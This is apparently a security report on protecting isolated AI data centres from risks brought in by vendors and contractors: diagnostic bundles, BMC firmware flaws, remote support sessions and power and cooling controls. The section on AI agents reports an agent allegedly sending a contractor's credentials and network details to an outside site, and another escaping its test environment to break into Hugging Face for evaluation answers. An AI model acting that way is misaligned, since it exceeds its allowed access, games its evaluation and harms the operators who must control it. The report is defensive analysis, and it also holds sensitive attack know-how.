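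Monitoring programs that run all the time can be easier to attack. In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in DCGM Exporter, which publishes GPU measurements over the network. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.2 and says an attacker could use it to overload the program without logging in. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0481* (2026), a flaw in AMD's equivalent program could let a remote attacker change GPU configurations and perhaps disable the GPUs. Even in a sealed facility, a contractor's laptop could reach such programs.

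### What leaves in a support bundle

NVDebug has more than 80 collectors for servers with Arm processors. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* lists collectors for the BMC's user accounts, network settings, firmware versions, certificates, system logs and crash dumps. Most of these look harmless individually, but a reader can combine them to learn how the operator has arranged its machines and which known firmware flaws might still work on them.

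Crash dumps are harder to assess because they preserve part of a computer's memory at the moment of failure. Depending on the settings, they could include an encryption key or a fragment of data from the running job. Other NVIDIA products produce their own bundles. NVIDIA's *Collecting Machine Diagnostic Information using nico-admin-cli* describes one that contains health alerts, BMC information and, optionally, logs from several systems.

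NVIDIA's *GPU Debug Guidelines* also asks for details of the application that was running, such as its framework and version numbers, and for links to its source code "if possible". An AI developer's training code may be among its most valuable secrets after the model weights.

By default, NVDebug saves the bundle in the temporary folder of the machine where it runs. A technician may copy it to a laptop and upload it to the server maker, which may forward it to NVIDIA. Each transfer can leave a copy behind, and the operator can delete only the copies on its own equipment. NVIDIA's *Log Collection Guide* recommends secure storage and a retention policy, but the vendor's policy applies to the vendor's copies unless a contract sets different terms.

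By default, NVDebug masks internet addresses and the passwords that staff gave it in text and JSON logs. It does not mask them in binary files such as crash dumps, and it is not guaranteed to find a key that another program wrote into a log. For another NVIDIA tool, NVIDIA's *BlueField Troubleshooting Guide* advises unpacking the archive, removing anything private by hand and repacking it. A careful person could do that for one server, but probably not for eight a day.

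Diagnostic files can put the customers who share them at risk, as happened at Okta, which manages logins for other firms. Okta's support staff often asked customers for a HAR file, a recording of a browser session that helps engineers reproduce a problem. These recordings can contain session tokens, which let anyone who holds them use a logged-in session without the password. In autumn 2023 an attacker got into Okta's support system and accessed files belonging to 134 customers, by Okta's count, then used stolen tokens to hijack the sessions of five of them.

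BeyondTrust, a security company and Okta customer, reported that the attacker tried to use a token from the file within 30 minutes of an administrator uploading it, so deleting the file when the ticket closed would have been too late. Okta concluded that the attacker had used a service account whose password an employee had saved in a personal Google account. Customers could not have known about this, and their only reliable protection was to remove the tokens from files before sending them.

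Unlike some of the Okta files, a stolen NVDebug bundle from a sealed facility would not let an attacker straight in, because passwords from inside the facility don't work over the internet. The bundle could still help someone who later gets into the building, or a group choosing which contractor to recruit.

### What comes in on laptops and USB drives

Lenovo has the technician connect a "client device", such as a laptop, through a hub to two ports on the same server. One port leads to the BMC and the other to the operating system's management network. Many operators keep these networks apart so that someone who takes over an operating system cannot easily reach the BMCs. An infected laptop would be connected to both networks for the length of the job.

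USB drives are also a normal part of the work. Exxact, which builds GPU servers, required results from the Field Diagnostic before it would handle returns for one older NVIDIA system, and its instructions describe how to load the tool onto a USB drive. An engineer carrying such a drive therefore doesn't look suspicious, so a malicious drive is hard for an escort to spot.

Stuxnet, the best-known attack on an isolated network, probably began with contractors. The program, which came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It spread between Windows computers by USB drive and local network until it reached the Siemens software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. It then changed how the centrifuges ran while showing operators normal readings. In Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) traced the infections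 they could examine to five organisations in Iran. The security company Kaspersky later identified most of them as industrial and engineering firms. The attackers seem to have infected suppliers, whose ordinary work then carried the program into the plant.

Stuxnet was unusually elaborate, but its use of USB drives was typical. *Jumping the Air Gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2021), from the security company ESET, compares 17 sets of malicious software built to attack isolated networks. All 17 used USB drives, and over three-quarters relied on shortcut or autorun files, which could make Windows start a program with little or no action by the user. The review could cover only malware that had been detected, so it may miss better-hidden methods. In 2024 ESET also described GoldenJackal, a group that had used USB drives to steal files from isolated computers at a European government organisation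 between 2022 and 2024.

None of these attacks is known to have affected a GPU cluster. GPU servers generally run Linux, where a Windows shortcut does nothing, so an attacker would need different software. But the service laptop and the computers that control the cooling might well run Windows.

### Controls and their costs

The most useful single step is for the operator to own the laptop that visiting engineers use for diagnostics. It stays on site, engineers use it under escort, and staff reinstall its software from a trusted copy after each job. The laptop costs almost nothing compared with the servers. The main expense is keeping every vendor's tools installed and licensed, and some vendors may refuse to put theirs on a machine they don't control. Engineers will also work more slowly on an unfamiliar computer.

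Even if the operator owns the laptop, connecting it to two networks is still a problem. According to NVIDIA's *Document History*, version 1.8.0 of NVDebug, released in August 2025, improved support for collecting from the BMC alone or from the host alone. An operator can therefore make two collections, with a different password for each, and join the results afterwards. This takes a little longer, but the laptop never connects to both networks. Either way, the operator should change the passwords when the job ends.

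The diagnostic software also needs checking before it reaches the laptop. The operator can verify the vendor's digital signature, test the program on a spare server and then "pin" it, so that staff may use only that version. Lenovo's instructions go straight from downloading NVDebug to unpacking it. They also require several supporting packages, which a sealed facility would have to get from internal copies.

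Pinning can also delay security fixes that the operator doesn't know about, as the September flaws show. NVIDIA dates version 1.7.0 to 12 June 2025, almost three months before it disclosed the flaws that the version fixed. Its summary of changes for 1.7.0 lists new collectors and better reports but no security fixes. An operator who had pinned 1.6 and read that summary would have seen little reason to repeat all the tests for a new version, and would have kept using the vulnerable one all summer. Operators who pin a tool need to have someone follow the vendor's security bulletins, and need to set a fixed date for routine updates even when nothing seems wrong.

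The original bulletins are more reliable than copies. For example, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates-NVIDIA NVDebug Tool* (2025) describes the three September flaws correctly, but its table of fixed versions lists the June flaw in place of the most serious of the three.

Sites commonly check incoming files at a scanning station, a separate computer that scans a visitor's drive and copies the approved files onto a drive that belongs to the site. NIST's general security catalogue likewise calls for the inspection of maintenance tools and media. Scanning catches known malware with little effort, but a state that has written new malware will have tested it against the same scanners. Copying the files to the site's own drive gives more protection, because the visitor's hardware, whatever is hidden in it, never connects to a server. Files that the scanner wrongly approves still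 get through, so the signature check matters too.

Outgoing bundles can pass through a data diode, a device that physically carries signals in only one direction, so an outside attacker cannot use it to send commands in. The diode does not stop secrets from leaving, and the sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived whole. It is also still a connection, so a facility that uses one does not meet the strict definition of sealed. Staff at a strictly sealed site can instead copy the bundle onto a new drive, carry the drive to a separate room for review and never bring it back.

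Either route is a poor way to steal model weights because the size of each bundle is limited. NVIDIA recommends at least 2 GB of free disk space for an archive on a heavily used rack. Suppose eight servers crash each day, as estimated earlier for a site with 100,000 GPUs, and each generates a bundle of that size. A thief who filled every bundle with stolen data would need about two months to move one terabyte (1,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 63 days). Keys and passwords, however, are small enough to fit in any bundle.

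Operators need to redact diagnostic files on site, before anyone outside sees them. Staff can leave out crash dumps by default and search text for keys as well as addresses. They can also give each address its own invented name and use that name throughout, so that an engineer can still follow a fault across logs. The operator has to maintain the software that does this, because log formats change with each version of the diagnostic tool.

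Vendors reply that they need diagnostic data to identify faults. NVIDIA warns that a return request without the logs "may result in delays". If NVIDIA's own test finds nothing wrong, the company asks which application was running, how often the fault occurs and how to reproduce it. Diagnosis can also require low-level data. Google Cloud's *Generate NVIDIA bug report for Blackwell GPUs* has some customers install additional NVIDIA firmware tools before generating the report, then confirm that it contains the tools' output.

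This objection is reasonable, though NVIDIA doesn't say how long the delays are. The operator can reduce them by keeping the complete bundle on site and sending a redacted copy first. If that isn't enough, the vendor's engineer can come and read the original on the operator's laptop. A developer that won't share its training code can often write a short program that triggers the same fault, though this takes some engineers' time.

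Spare machines cover the delay when one server breaks, but not when a fault appears on hundreds of new machines in the same week. The vendor may then need detailed data from many servers to find the common cause. The operator should decide in advance who may approve this fuller release of data, because the people under pressure to restart the training run are the most likely to send everything.

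## Management controllers and remote support

The password for the baseboard management controller (BMC) is the most powerful one that a technician gives to NVDebug. A site with 12,500 servers depends on these controllers, because staff cannot walk to a machine every time it hangs. But anyone who takes over a BMC can do most of what a person standing at the server could do with a keyboard, a USB drive and the power switch. If vendors can connect from their own offices, whoever takes over the BMC might be in another country.

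### A second computer on every board

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a complete computer. *Lights Out*, an August 2026 conference talk by HD Moore of the network security company runZero, describes its separate processor, memory, storage and user accounts. The BMC has power whenever the server is connected to live mains, so it starts before the server and keeps running after staff shut the server down, until the mains power is cut.

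When a server hangs, an administrator connects to its baseboard management controller (BMC) over the out-of-band network and logs in with an account that exists only on the BMC. That one login lets the administrator see the server's screen, type as if sitting in front of it, switch the power off and on, and rewrite the firmware. With the same login, they can also attach a disk image that the server treats as a USB drive and boot the server from it. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the company's DGX H100 GPU servers rely on BMCs.

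Some BMCs have a dedicated network port. Others share the server's network card, which puts them behind the firewall rules written for the server. Moore points out that the same chips support both arrangements and that a command to the BMC can switch between them. To find out which network a BMC is on, an operator therefore has to check its settings as well as the cables.

The BMC also has an internal connection to the server. On many models, software with administrator rights on the server can use this connection to send the BMC commands without a BMC password. This is convenient for updates, but someone who has taken over the operating system may be able to create a BMC account or install altered firmware. Disconnecting the BMC's network cable does not disable the internal connection.

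### Why security software misses it

Security software on a server runs inside the operating system and inspects that system's programs, files and connections. It cannot scan the BMC's programs, which run on a separate processor with its own memory. Traffic on a dedicated BMC port also bypasses the operating system. *BMC&C*, a 2023 study by the firmware security company Eclypsium, reports that an intruder's typing through the BMC's remote keyboard reaches the server as ordinary keystrokes, which security software cannot distinguish from an administrator's.

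Some controllers can read the server's memory directly. Moore cites work from 2019 in which researchers used an HPE controller to recover encryption keys from a machine that the NotPetya malware had locked. A thief could use the same access to steal model weights, which often pass through a server's main memory on their way to the GPUs.

The usual ways of cleaning an infected server, such as reinstalling the operating system, rewrite the server's disk but do not affect the BMC, whose firmware is on a separate chip. Updating that firmware should remove any malware, but iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, faked the update and remained in place. The version number that a BMC reports is therefore weak evidence that its firmware is clean, and operators need a check that does not depend on the BMC's software, such as attestation by separate hardware.

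Eclypsium goes too far, however, when it claims in *A Historic First* (2025) that network monitoring is "blind" to a compromised BMC. Its own 2023 advice included watching for outbound traffic from BMCs. A BMC normally communicates with a few management machines, so anyone monitoring its traffic should notice a connection to anything else.

### From one controller to a fleet

Many BMCs still support IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface), an old standard for managing servers remotely. Its login procedure uses the actual password in a calculation, so the BMC must store every password in recoverable form. An intruder with full control of one BMC can recover them too. If the operator has set the same password everywhere, as NVIDIA's sample configuration file for NVDebug does for several servers, the intruder has the password for all of them.

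A shared management network is a risk even if every BMC has a different password. A BMC is usually a small Linux computer, so an intruder who controls one can use it to attack other machines on the network. Large sites buy thousands of identical servers, so a flaw in one is probably present in the rest. In Eclypsium's worst case, the intruder makes every server on the network restart endlessly and locks administrators out of the BMCs they would normally use to stop it.

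Staff would then have to visit each machine. If it took 15 minutes to cut the power, restore the BMC's firmware and check the result, 12,500 servers would need 3,125 hours of work, or about 390 eight-hour shifts. Some implants might take longer to remove, and Eclypsium warns that removal can require specialised tools and even soldering. Spare machines, which make ordinary repairs tolerable, would not help because their BMCs are on the same network. This scenario is projected from flaws that Eclypsium had tested, and no public report describes a similar attack on an AI facility.

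Management software can also give users a path to systems that the network isolates from them. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* disclosed a flaw in Ironic, a program that many operators use to set up physical servers. A malicious user with permission to deploy a server could send commands to that server's BMC through Ironic's connection to the out-of-band network, without needing their own.

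### Flaws in the firmware

NVIDIA's security researchers examined a common BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers. They had no source code, so they reverse-engineered the copy on a device. They found 18 flaws and built nine working exploits. Some attacks required a BMC login, but at least one did not.

The causes were often elementary. The firmware stored encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypted them, and it lacked the defences against memory attacks that ordinary operating systems have had for years. After taking control of the BMC, the researchers opened an administrator's command line on the server without needing its password. The study, which Moore dates to 2023, covered one firmware package, but AMI's customers had installed that package widely outside NVIDIA's own products. AMI worked with NVIDIA on fixes.

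In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed another flaw in AMI's firmware, CVE-2024-54085. The BMC accepted certain requests without a login if they appeared to come from its host server, and an outsider could forge these requests. An attacker needed only access to the management interface to gain full control. AMI rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*.

On 25 June 2025 CISA added the flaw to the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Eclypsium describes it as the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. The listing is good evidence that someone exploited the flaw, but CISA identified no attacker or victim in its notice and did not indicate how often the flaw had been used. Attacks on BMCs began earlier, and Moore lists ransomware that got in through them in 2018. Eclypsium had reported a very similar flaw in the same firmware in 2023,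 which suggests that fixing one mistake at a time has not corrected the underlying design.

Moore's talk covered the broadest study so far. His team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, unpacked them and used AI models to look for flaws in the reconstructed code. They then tried to disprove each lead by running some of the firmware in emulation and testing on physical servers. The 123 confirmed findings, nine of them critical and 14 high in severity, span 31 vendors. The affected products include Dell's iDRAC, HPE's iLO, Supermicro's controllers, AMI's MegaRAC and the open-source OpenBMC, according to runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*.

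An attacker needs a valid login to exploit most of the findings, but four more serious attack chains, on three vendors' software, let an outsider with no password become an administrator. The physical tests covered nine servers from only two vendors, so many of the other findings presumably rest on emulation or reading code. The work used 38 billion tokens in a month, which a well-funded attacker could easily afford.

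### On the internet and on internal networks

BMCs should never be reachable from the internet, but tens of thousands are. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* reported that researchers at the security company Lava counted 36,872 BMCs answering from public addresses in July 2026. Of these, 24,650 returned a password hash before login. A hash is a scrambled value derived from the password, and an attacker can test guesses against it on their own computers without triggering an alarm. Lava estimated that attackers could crack about a third of the hashes using public word lists or predictable factory password patterns.

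Two of the exposed controllers belonged to a US company that rents out GPU servers and has a published policy allowing outside testing. Both still had the password from the factory sticker, a string of ten capital letters. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try every such string in an hour. The researchers stopped once they had recovered the passwords, and the company closed the exposure. Supermicro, which made the hardware, repeated its advice to change factory passwords and said it would consider longer ones.

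The weakness behind this count has been public since 2013. As BTW Media notes, Lava measured how often it still appears and did not discover a new flaw. Moore's scan supports the total, although one of his slides gives 24,129 hosts that disclosed a hash and another gives 23,288. But both teams drew on the search engine Shodan to find their targets, so they may have missed the same machines.

An air-gapped facility has no BMCs on the internet, which makes Moore's figures for company networks more relevant to it.

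| Measure | Public internet | Internal company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Management devices in the sample | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Disclosed a password hash before login | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |
| Open without a password through flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Open without a password once runZero's new flaws are included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

Internal devices look worse than those on the internet on every measure, partly because of how the devices were counted. The internet total includes about 28,000 decoys that security researchers and companies had set up to attract attackers, which Moore's team did not test. Without the decoys, the share open through old and new flaws is about 29% in both groups. Internal devices are still about twice as likely to disclose a hash and more than three times as likely to be open through an old flaw.

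A likely explanation is that attackers and scanners have already found the weakest machines on the internet, and their owners have fixed or removed them. Nothing forces owners to do the same for machines behind a firewall. Moore's team found 694 HPE controllers still using their factory password, and only six of them were on the internet.

The internal sample is a poor guide to how many BMCs in a sealed facility are vulnerable, because it came from company inventories rather than AI facilities, and the slides do not separate well-isolated management networks from ordinary office networks. It does show that companies have left BMCs unsecured even when keeping them off the internet. This matters because an infected service laptop connects from inside the network.

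### Firmware that outlasts a tenant

AI developers often rent whole servers, which later go to other customers. In *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019), Eclypsium tested whether a change to a server's BMC would remain when the next customer received it. They rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud and recorded its serial number. They added a BMC account and changed one bit of the firmware, inside a comment where it could do no harm. Then they returned the server and rented more under a different account until they got the same machine.

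IBM's cleaning process had deleted the extra account but left the altered firmware in place. It had also kept the BMC's logs, from which a new customer could learn about the previous one, and had not changed the main administrator password. A malicious tenant could therefore have rented a server briefly and left a program in the firmware to target the next customer. Eclypsium called the weakness Cloudborne.

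IBM rated the problem low in severity, while Eclypsium rated it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium first wrote to IBM in September 2018, and IBM published its response in February 2019, one day before the research came out. IBM reportedly began rewriting the firmware between customers, but Tech Monitor reported Eclypsium's claim that it still had access on the day of publication.

Eclypsium was right about the severity, because a BMC has more control over a server than any defence the next tenant could install. But the experiment showed only that a harmless change survived from one rental to the next. The researchers also chose a data centre with few servers of the right type so that they could rent the same one again. An attacker targeting a particular victim would have needed luck or many rentals.

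Moore reports that providers of rented servers now disable the internal channel between the server and its BMC, which closes the route that Eclypsium used. But his team also found that an unsigned backup of one vendor's BMC settings could leave a program on the controller that a reset did not remove. A developer should therefore ask its host to rewrite the BMC's firmware and settings from trusted copies and change its passwords whenever a server changes tenants. It makes sense to do the same when a server comes back from repair.

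### Securing the out-of-band network

Moore's first recommendation is to turn IPMI off and use Redfish, its modern replacement. This ends the disclosure of password hashes, which the IPMI standard requires. Redfish software can also have serious flaws, such as CVE-2024-54085 in AMI's implementation. Moore also advises giving every BMC its own username and password and disabling the internal channel, although disabling it may stop some monitoring and update tools from working.

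Preventing BMCs from communicating with each other is probably the measure that most improves security for the effort in a large AI cluster. Administrators need to reach every BMC, but BMCs seldom need to contact each other. If each can reach only the management station, an intruder who takes over one server in a cluster of 12,500 cannot easily move on to the others. The restriction requires extra network configuration and makes the management station a more attractive target.

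Firmware updates are harder because staff at a sealed facility have to carry each one in and test it, and a bad update can disable a server completely. But runZero has drafted 35 security advisories and will publish technical details as its disclosure deadlines pass. Operators that update their BMCs once a year will run them with publicly documented flaws for much of 2027.

### A remote support session

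When the operator's staff cannot diagnose a fault, they open a ticket and the vendor assigns an engineer, who may be on another continent. Someone at the facility then opens a connection, for example by starting a session in a support program or changing a firewall rule. The engineer logs in to the support service, which often runs in a cloud, and connects from there to an intermediate machine and then to the faulty server. When the work is finished, staff should close the connection, disable the engineer's account, change any password the engineer saw and remove any software the engineer installed.

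The operator can check that the right account has connected, but not who is using it or whether that person's computer has malware. Recording the session helps an investigation more than it prevents harm. The steps at the end of a session are the easiest to skip, because the server is working again and staff have other work. An operator can automate these steps with a session broker, which grants access for one job and then withdraws it.

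A strictly sealed facility cannot allow any of this. Its staff can instead phone the vendor from outside the protected rooms and bring the instructions back, which avoids the need for a network connection. They may still be typing commands they don't understand for someone they can't see.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

Microsoft ran a version of that arrangement for nearly a decade. The US Defense Department required that people handling its sensitive data be US citizens or permanent residents, but many of Microsoft's engineers were abroad, including in China. Microsoft therefore used "digital escorts", US-based workers with security clearances. The investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed the programme in July 2025. In a typical session, it reported, the foreign engineer briefly explained the job, such as updating a firewall or reading logs, and the escort copied the engineer's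 commands into the government's cloud.

The escorts often could not judge what they were pasting. One told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." A former Microsoft engineer said an escort would have no way to notice if a script with a harmless name did something else. Around 2016, a project manager warned that the relatively low pay would not attract people with the right skills.

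Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer systems and that escorts received training on the commands they used. A former vice-president who had helped develop the programme said audit logs and other safeguards kept the remaining risk minimal. Logs help only if the person reading them knows more than the escort did. ProPublica reported a serious exposure but did not identify any engineer who had exploited it.

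The government's oversight was also weak. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement, but a security plan that ProPublica obtained did not mention foreign engineers. The Defense Department's IT agency did not know about the programme until reporters asked. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the department's cloud systems that July. It later confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in a cloud service for other parts of the government.

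In September 2025 the Defense Department banned the use of China-based staff on its systems and required escorts to be "technically qualified" in what they supervise. Logs must now identify the escort and the person escorted, and record each command and changed setting. These rules demand more technical knowledge from escorts than the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues does. An AI operator could go further by asking the vendor for the whole script in advance and having its own engineers read it and run it on a spare server, though this adds hours to a repair.

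### When the support company is the way in

An escort who supervises a remote support session cannot stop an intruder who bypasses it. BeyondTrust, which had noticed the theft of Okta's support files in 2023, sells software for remote technical support. On 8 December 2024 it told the US Treasury that an attacker had obtained a key that protected its cloud service. With that key, the attacker overrode the service's security, connected to some Treasury workstations and accessed unclassified documents. The Treasury described the attack in a letter to the Senate on 30 December, attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state and said it had no evidence that the attacker still had access.

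TechTarget reported that, according to BeyondTrust, the attack affected a limited number of customers. The Stack reported that at the time of the letter, BeyondTrust had not explained how the attacker got the key. The company's investigation uncovered a separate flaw in its software, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The Treasury would have been vulnerable even with perfect passwords, because the stolen key belonged to its supplier.

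An operator can reduce this risk by running the support software on its own machines and holding the keys itself. It then has to install security fixes promptly, which a cloud supplier would otherwise do. A simpler precaution is to leave the outside connection physically unplugged until a support ticket requires it. An attacker with a stolen key could then connect only during a support session, when staff are watching.

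### AI agents at the keyboard

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task by running commands, could take over some of this support work. It could read a failed server's logs at any hour, compare them with thousands of earlier faults and suggest a repair. If the model runs on the facility's own machines, the logs can stay on site. But an agent with a technician's password has the same access as the technician and may use it in ways the technician did not intend.

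WIRED reported such a case in October 2026, citing unnamed sources. A contractor employed by the consulting firm Accenture allegedly connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and gave the agent their login details so that it could write code and start cloud servers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026), which summarises WIRED's article, this gave the agent administrator access. The agent then seems to have sent the contractor's credentials and details of the network's layout to an outside website.

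The agent reportedly ran for two months before anyone noticed, and WIRED's sources said Accenture did not at first report it to the government. *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), another summary, by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that NIST had marked the website as high-risk. A flaw there could let attackers feed instructions to AI programming agents and steal credentials.

Accenture said the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", but did not tell WIRED who had investigated. The Pentagon declined to comment on its systems. Anthropic pointed to its usage policy, which forbids bypassing security controls without authorisation. Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right, because the sources for the allegations are unnamed and the investigation is unpublished.

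The network handles unclassified information and is connected to the internet. WIRED found no evidence that hackers had entered classified networks, but experts told WIRED that staff test some code on this network before moving it to isolated classified ones. An attacker with the leaked credentials could have hidden malicious code there, and the normal update process could have carried it onto the classified networks. An isolated AI facility that imports diagnostic tools and firmware has the same weakness.

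An agent can also cause harm without an attacker directing it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to look for software flaws escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find answers to its evaluation. Nobody had told it to attack the company. Former officials and security experts quoted in Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) expect contractors and old systems to open similar routes into government networks.

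Human approval works better for a few consequential actions than for hundreds of routine ones. A person who has to approve every command has the same job as Microsoft's digital escorts, except that an agent issues commands much faster than an engineer. An operator could let an agent read logs freely through its own account and restart servers that staff have already taken out of service. Anything involving BMC passwords, firmware or network settings would go to a technician capable of writing the command themselves. These limits would make the agent less useful, but most of the time it saves probably comes from reading logs.

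## Power and cooling contractors

The firms that maintain power and cooling rarely need server passwords. They work on operational technology (OT), which NIST's draft on AI data centres does not cover. One wrong OT command can stop every server in a hall, and if the hall is liquid-cooled, staff may have less than a minute to prevent the shutdown.

### From the sensor to the vendor's portal

Air cannot remove heat fast enough from the densest racks, so operators pump liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips. A coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet containing pumps and a heat exchanger, drives this liquid around a closed loop and transfers its heat to the building's water circuit, which leads to chillers or cooling towers. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) describes the rack end of the loop, where each branch has temperature sensors, flow sensors and control valves.

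The sensors send their readings to a controller, a small industrial computer that sets the pump speeds and valve positions. The building management system (BMS) collects data from controllers across the site, displays alarms and lets staff change settings such as the target temperature. Some manufacturers also run a portal, an online service that lets their engineers see the equipment's readings and sometimes change its settings or software. Someone who logs in to a controller can usually affect only one machine, while someone who logs in to the BMS or the portal can affect all of them.

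Electrical equipment has a similar chain. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carries the load on batteries until the generators start, and it often has a network card that reports to the BMS and accepts commands.

Each manufacturer typically has an account on its own equipment. The controls contractor that programmed the BMS may have wider access than any manufacturer, and sometimes holds the only up-to-date copy of the program. Another firm may run the plant from day to day. Contractors can outnumber the operator's own staff. A former official of South Korea's National Information Resources Service, which runs the government's data centres, said the service had about 300 civil servants and about 1,000 contract staff. These figures are not limited to power and cooling, and appear in a review by the country's AI strategy committee, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026).

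Many controllers still use Modbus, a protocol from 1979, or BACnet, a building standard from 1995. A basic Modbus message contains a device number, a code for the action, some data and a checksum that catches transmission errors. It has no field for a password or signature, so the controller cannot tell the BMS from a contractor's laptop on the same network. This was reasonable when the wires stayed inside a locked plant room, because anyone who could send a command could also turn a valve by hand. Engineers later sent the same messages over ordinary networks, which removed that protection. Secure versions of both protocols exist, but the equipment can stay in service for decades, so operators often put a gateway that checks identities in front of it instead of replacing it.

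### Stopping the hall and crossing into it

An attacker who controls the power and cooling plant can stop or damage the facility. To steal or alter a model, the attacker also needs either a network link from the building systems to the computing systems or a credential that works on both.

Operators tend to create such links for convenience. Staff may use one account for the BMS and the servers, or leak sensors inside a rack may report through the servers' management network. Monitoring software is another likely link because operators find it useful to see power, cooling and racks on one screen. In 2025 CISA published an advisory on flaws in one such program, Schneider Electric's EcoStruxure IT Data Center Expert, and recommended that operators minimise the network exposure of all their control devices.

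### What the refrigeration contractor's password opened

In the best-known case of crossing over, thieves took 40 million payment card numbers and 70 million records of personal information from the US retailer Target in late 2013. *Breaking the Target* (2017) puts the cost of reissuing the cards at more than $200 million. The thieves reportedly got in with a login stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, after sending it infected emails. The breach apparently did not begin with the firm's refrigeration work.

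The company's president, Fazio, wrote in *Statement on Target data breach* that the firm used its connection to Target only for electronic billing, contracts and project management, and did not remotely monitor or control any of Target's heating, cooling or refrigeration. This contradicts the common account of the breach as an attack through the air conditioning. Fazio had an interest in playing down the firm's role, but the Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) supports his account. It cites a former member of Target's security team who thought the login had probably opened Ariba, Target's external billing system.

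The security journalist Brian Krebs instead reported in KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the thieves had stolen credentials for a virtual private network, which Fazio's technicians used to connect to Target remotely. That might have given the thieves broader access than a billing website would, but neither account involves a cooling system.

Public accounts do not establish how the thieves got from this login to the tills, but it could have been easy. According to an internal report obtained by KrebsOnSecurity, Verizon consultants whom Target hired days after the breach found "no controls limiting their access to any system" once inside the network. They reached the tills in one store through a deli scale in another, and cracked 86% of more than 547,000 passwords within a week. Target would not confirm that the report was genuine.

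An AI operator should therefore treat a cooling firm's billing account as a possible way in for attackers, and keep supplier portals on a network with no path to the facility. Requiring a second login factor would also help. Senate Commerce Committee staff cite a former manager who said Target rarely required one from its smaller contractors. The staff also report that Fazio relied on a free anti-malware program that did not scan in real time. Small mechanical firms often can't afford much better, so an operator should plan for one of them to have its passwords stolen.

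### How long the coolant lasts

Stopping the hall needs no such crossing and can happen very quickly. Suppose the CDU stops removing heat but the pumps keep the liquid moving. The time until the liquid gets too hot is its mass, times the energy needed to warm a kilogram by one degree, times the allowable temperature rise, divided by the rack's power. For a 120 kW rack with 50 kg of water and an allowable rise of 20°C, this is 50 × 4,186 × 20 ÷ 120,000, or about 35 seconds.

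Published values mostly shorten this time. CUDO Compute's *Designing AI Factories* reports that suppliers already ship racks of 100 to 150 kW. At 150 kW, the same amount of water lasts 28 seconds. The allowable temperature rise matters even more. Vertiv engineer Steve Madara gives 45°C as the typical upper limit for the coolant in the company's *Engineering thermal resilience for next gen workloads*. If the water normally arrives at 40°C, it can warm by only 5 K, which gives the 120 kW rack less than nine seconds. Introl's *Liquid Cooling vs Air* (2025) likewise gives under ten seconds at full load for systems that pipe coolant directly to the chips. The mass of water depends on the pipework, so each operator has to measure its own.

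The margin is even smaller if the pumps stop, because each chip then has only the water in its own plate to absorb its heat. A 1,000-watt chip heats 50 grams of water by 20 K in about four seconds (0.05 × 4,186 × 20 ÷ 1,000), although the metal absorbs some heat too. Madara puts the longest tolerable interruption at one second. Vertiv sells backup power for cooling equipment and has a reason to emphasise the danger, but the calculation above also gives a margin of seconds.

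Another Vertiv claim is less convincing. Bray warns in *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* that thirty seconds without cooling is long enough to damage chips permanently. CUDO Compute points out that GPUs slow down when they reach their thermal limit, so a stalled training run seems more likely than widespread chip damage. Overheating can still shorten the equipment's life.

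Real systems add time in several ways. ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, describes designs with larger pipes or a small storage tank that hold extra coolant while the central plant responds. Ten times the water would give the example rack nearly six minutes. Operators can also put the pumps on a UPS. ICT Today (2025) describes paired pumps that switch over automatically. According to Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026), spare pumps, sensors or whole units take over in most failures other than leaks.

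Spares work well against faults that affect one part at a time. They give much less protection against someone who can log in to every CDU with the manufacturer's account, because that person can stop the main unit and the spare together. Automatic protection can also cause an outage. Some systems shut down when they detect a leak, so a false reading could stop working equipment.

### Flaws in power and cooling products

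In May 2025 CISA warned of flaws in two Vertiv communication cards, the Liebert RDU101 and the IS-UNITY. One flaw let an attacker bypass the login. That flaw and a second one each scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty had reported the flaws, and Vertiv issued new firmware.

Claroty reported in June 2026 that an attacker could make a UPS switch off its output, which would cut power to everything it supplies. Facilities Dive quotes Claroty's report as saying that this one flaw could affect "an entire facility", but that is the worst case. A large site divides its load among many UPSs and often feeds each rack from two of them, so the attacker would need to reach many cards. Identical firmware and a shared network could make that easy, as with BMCs.

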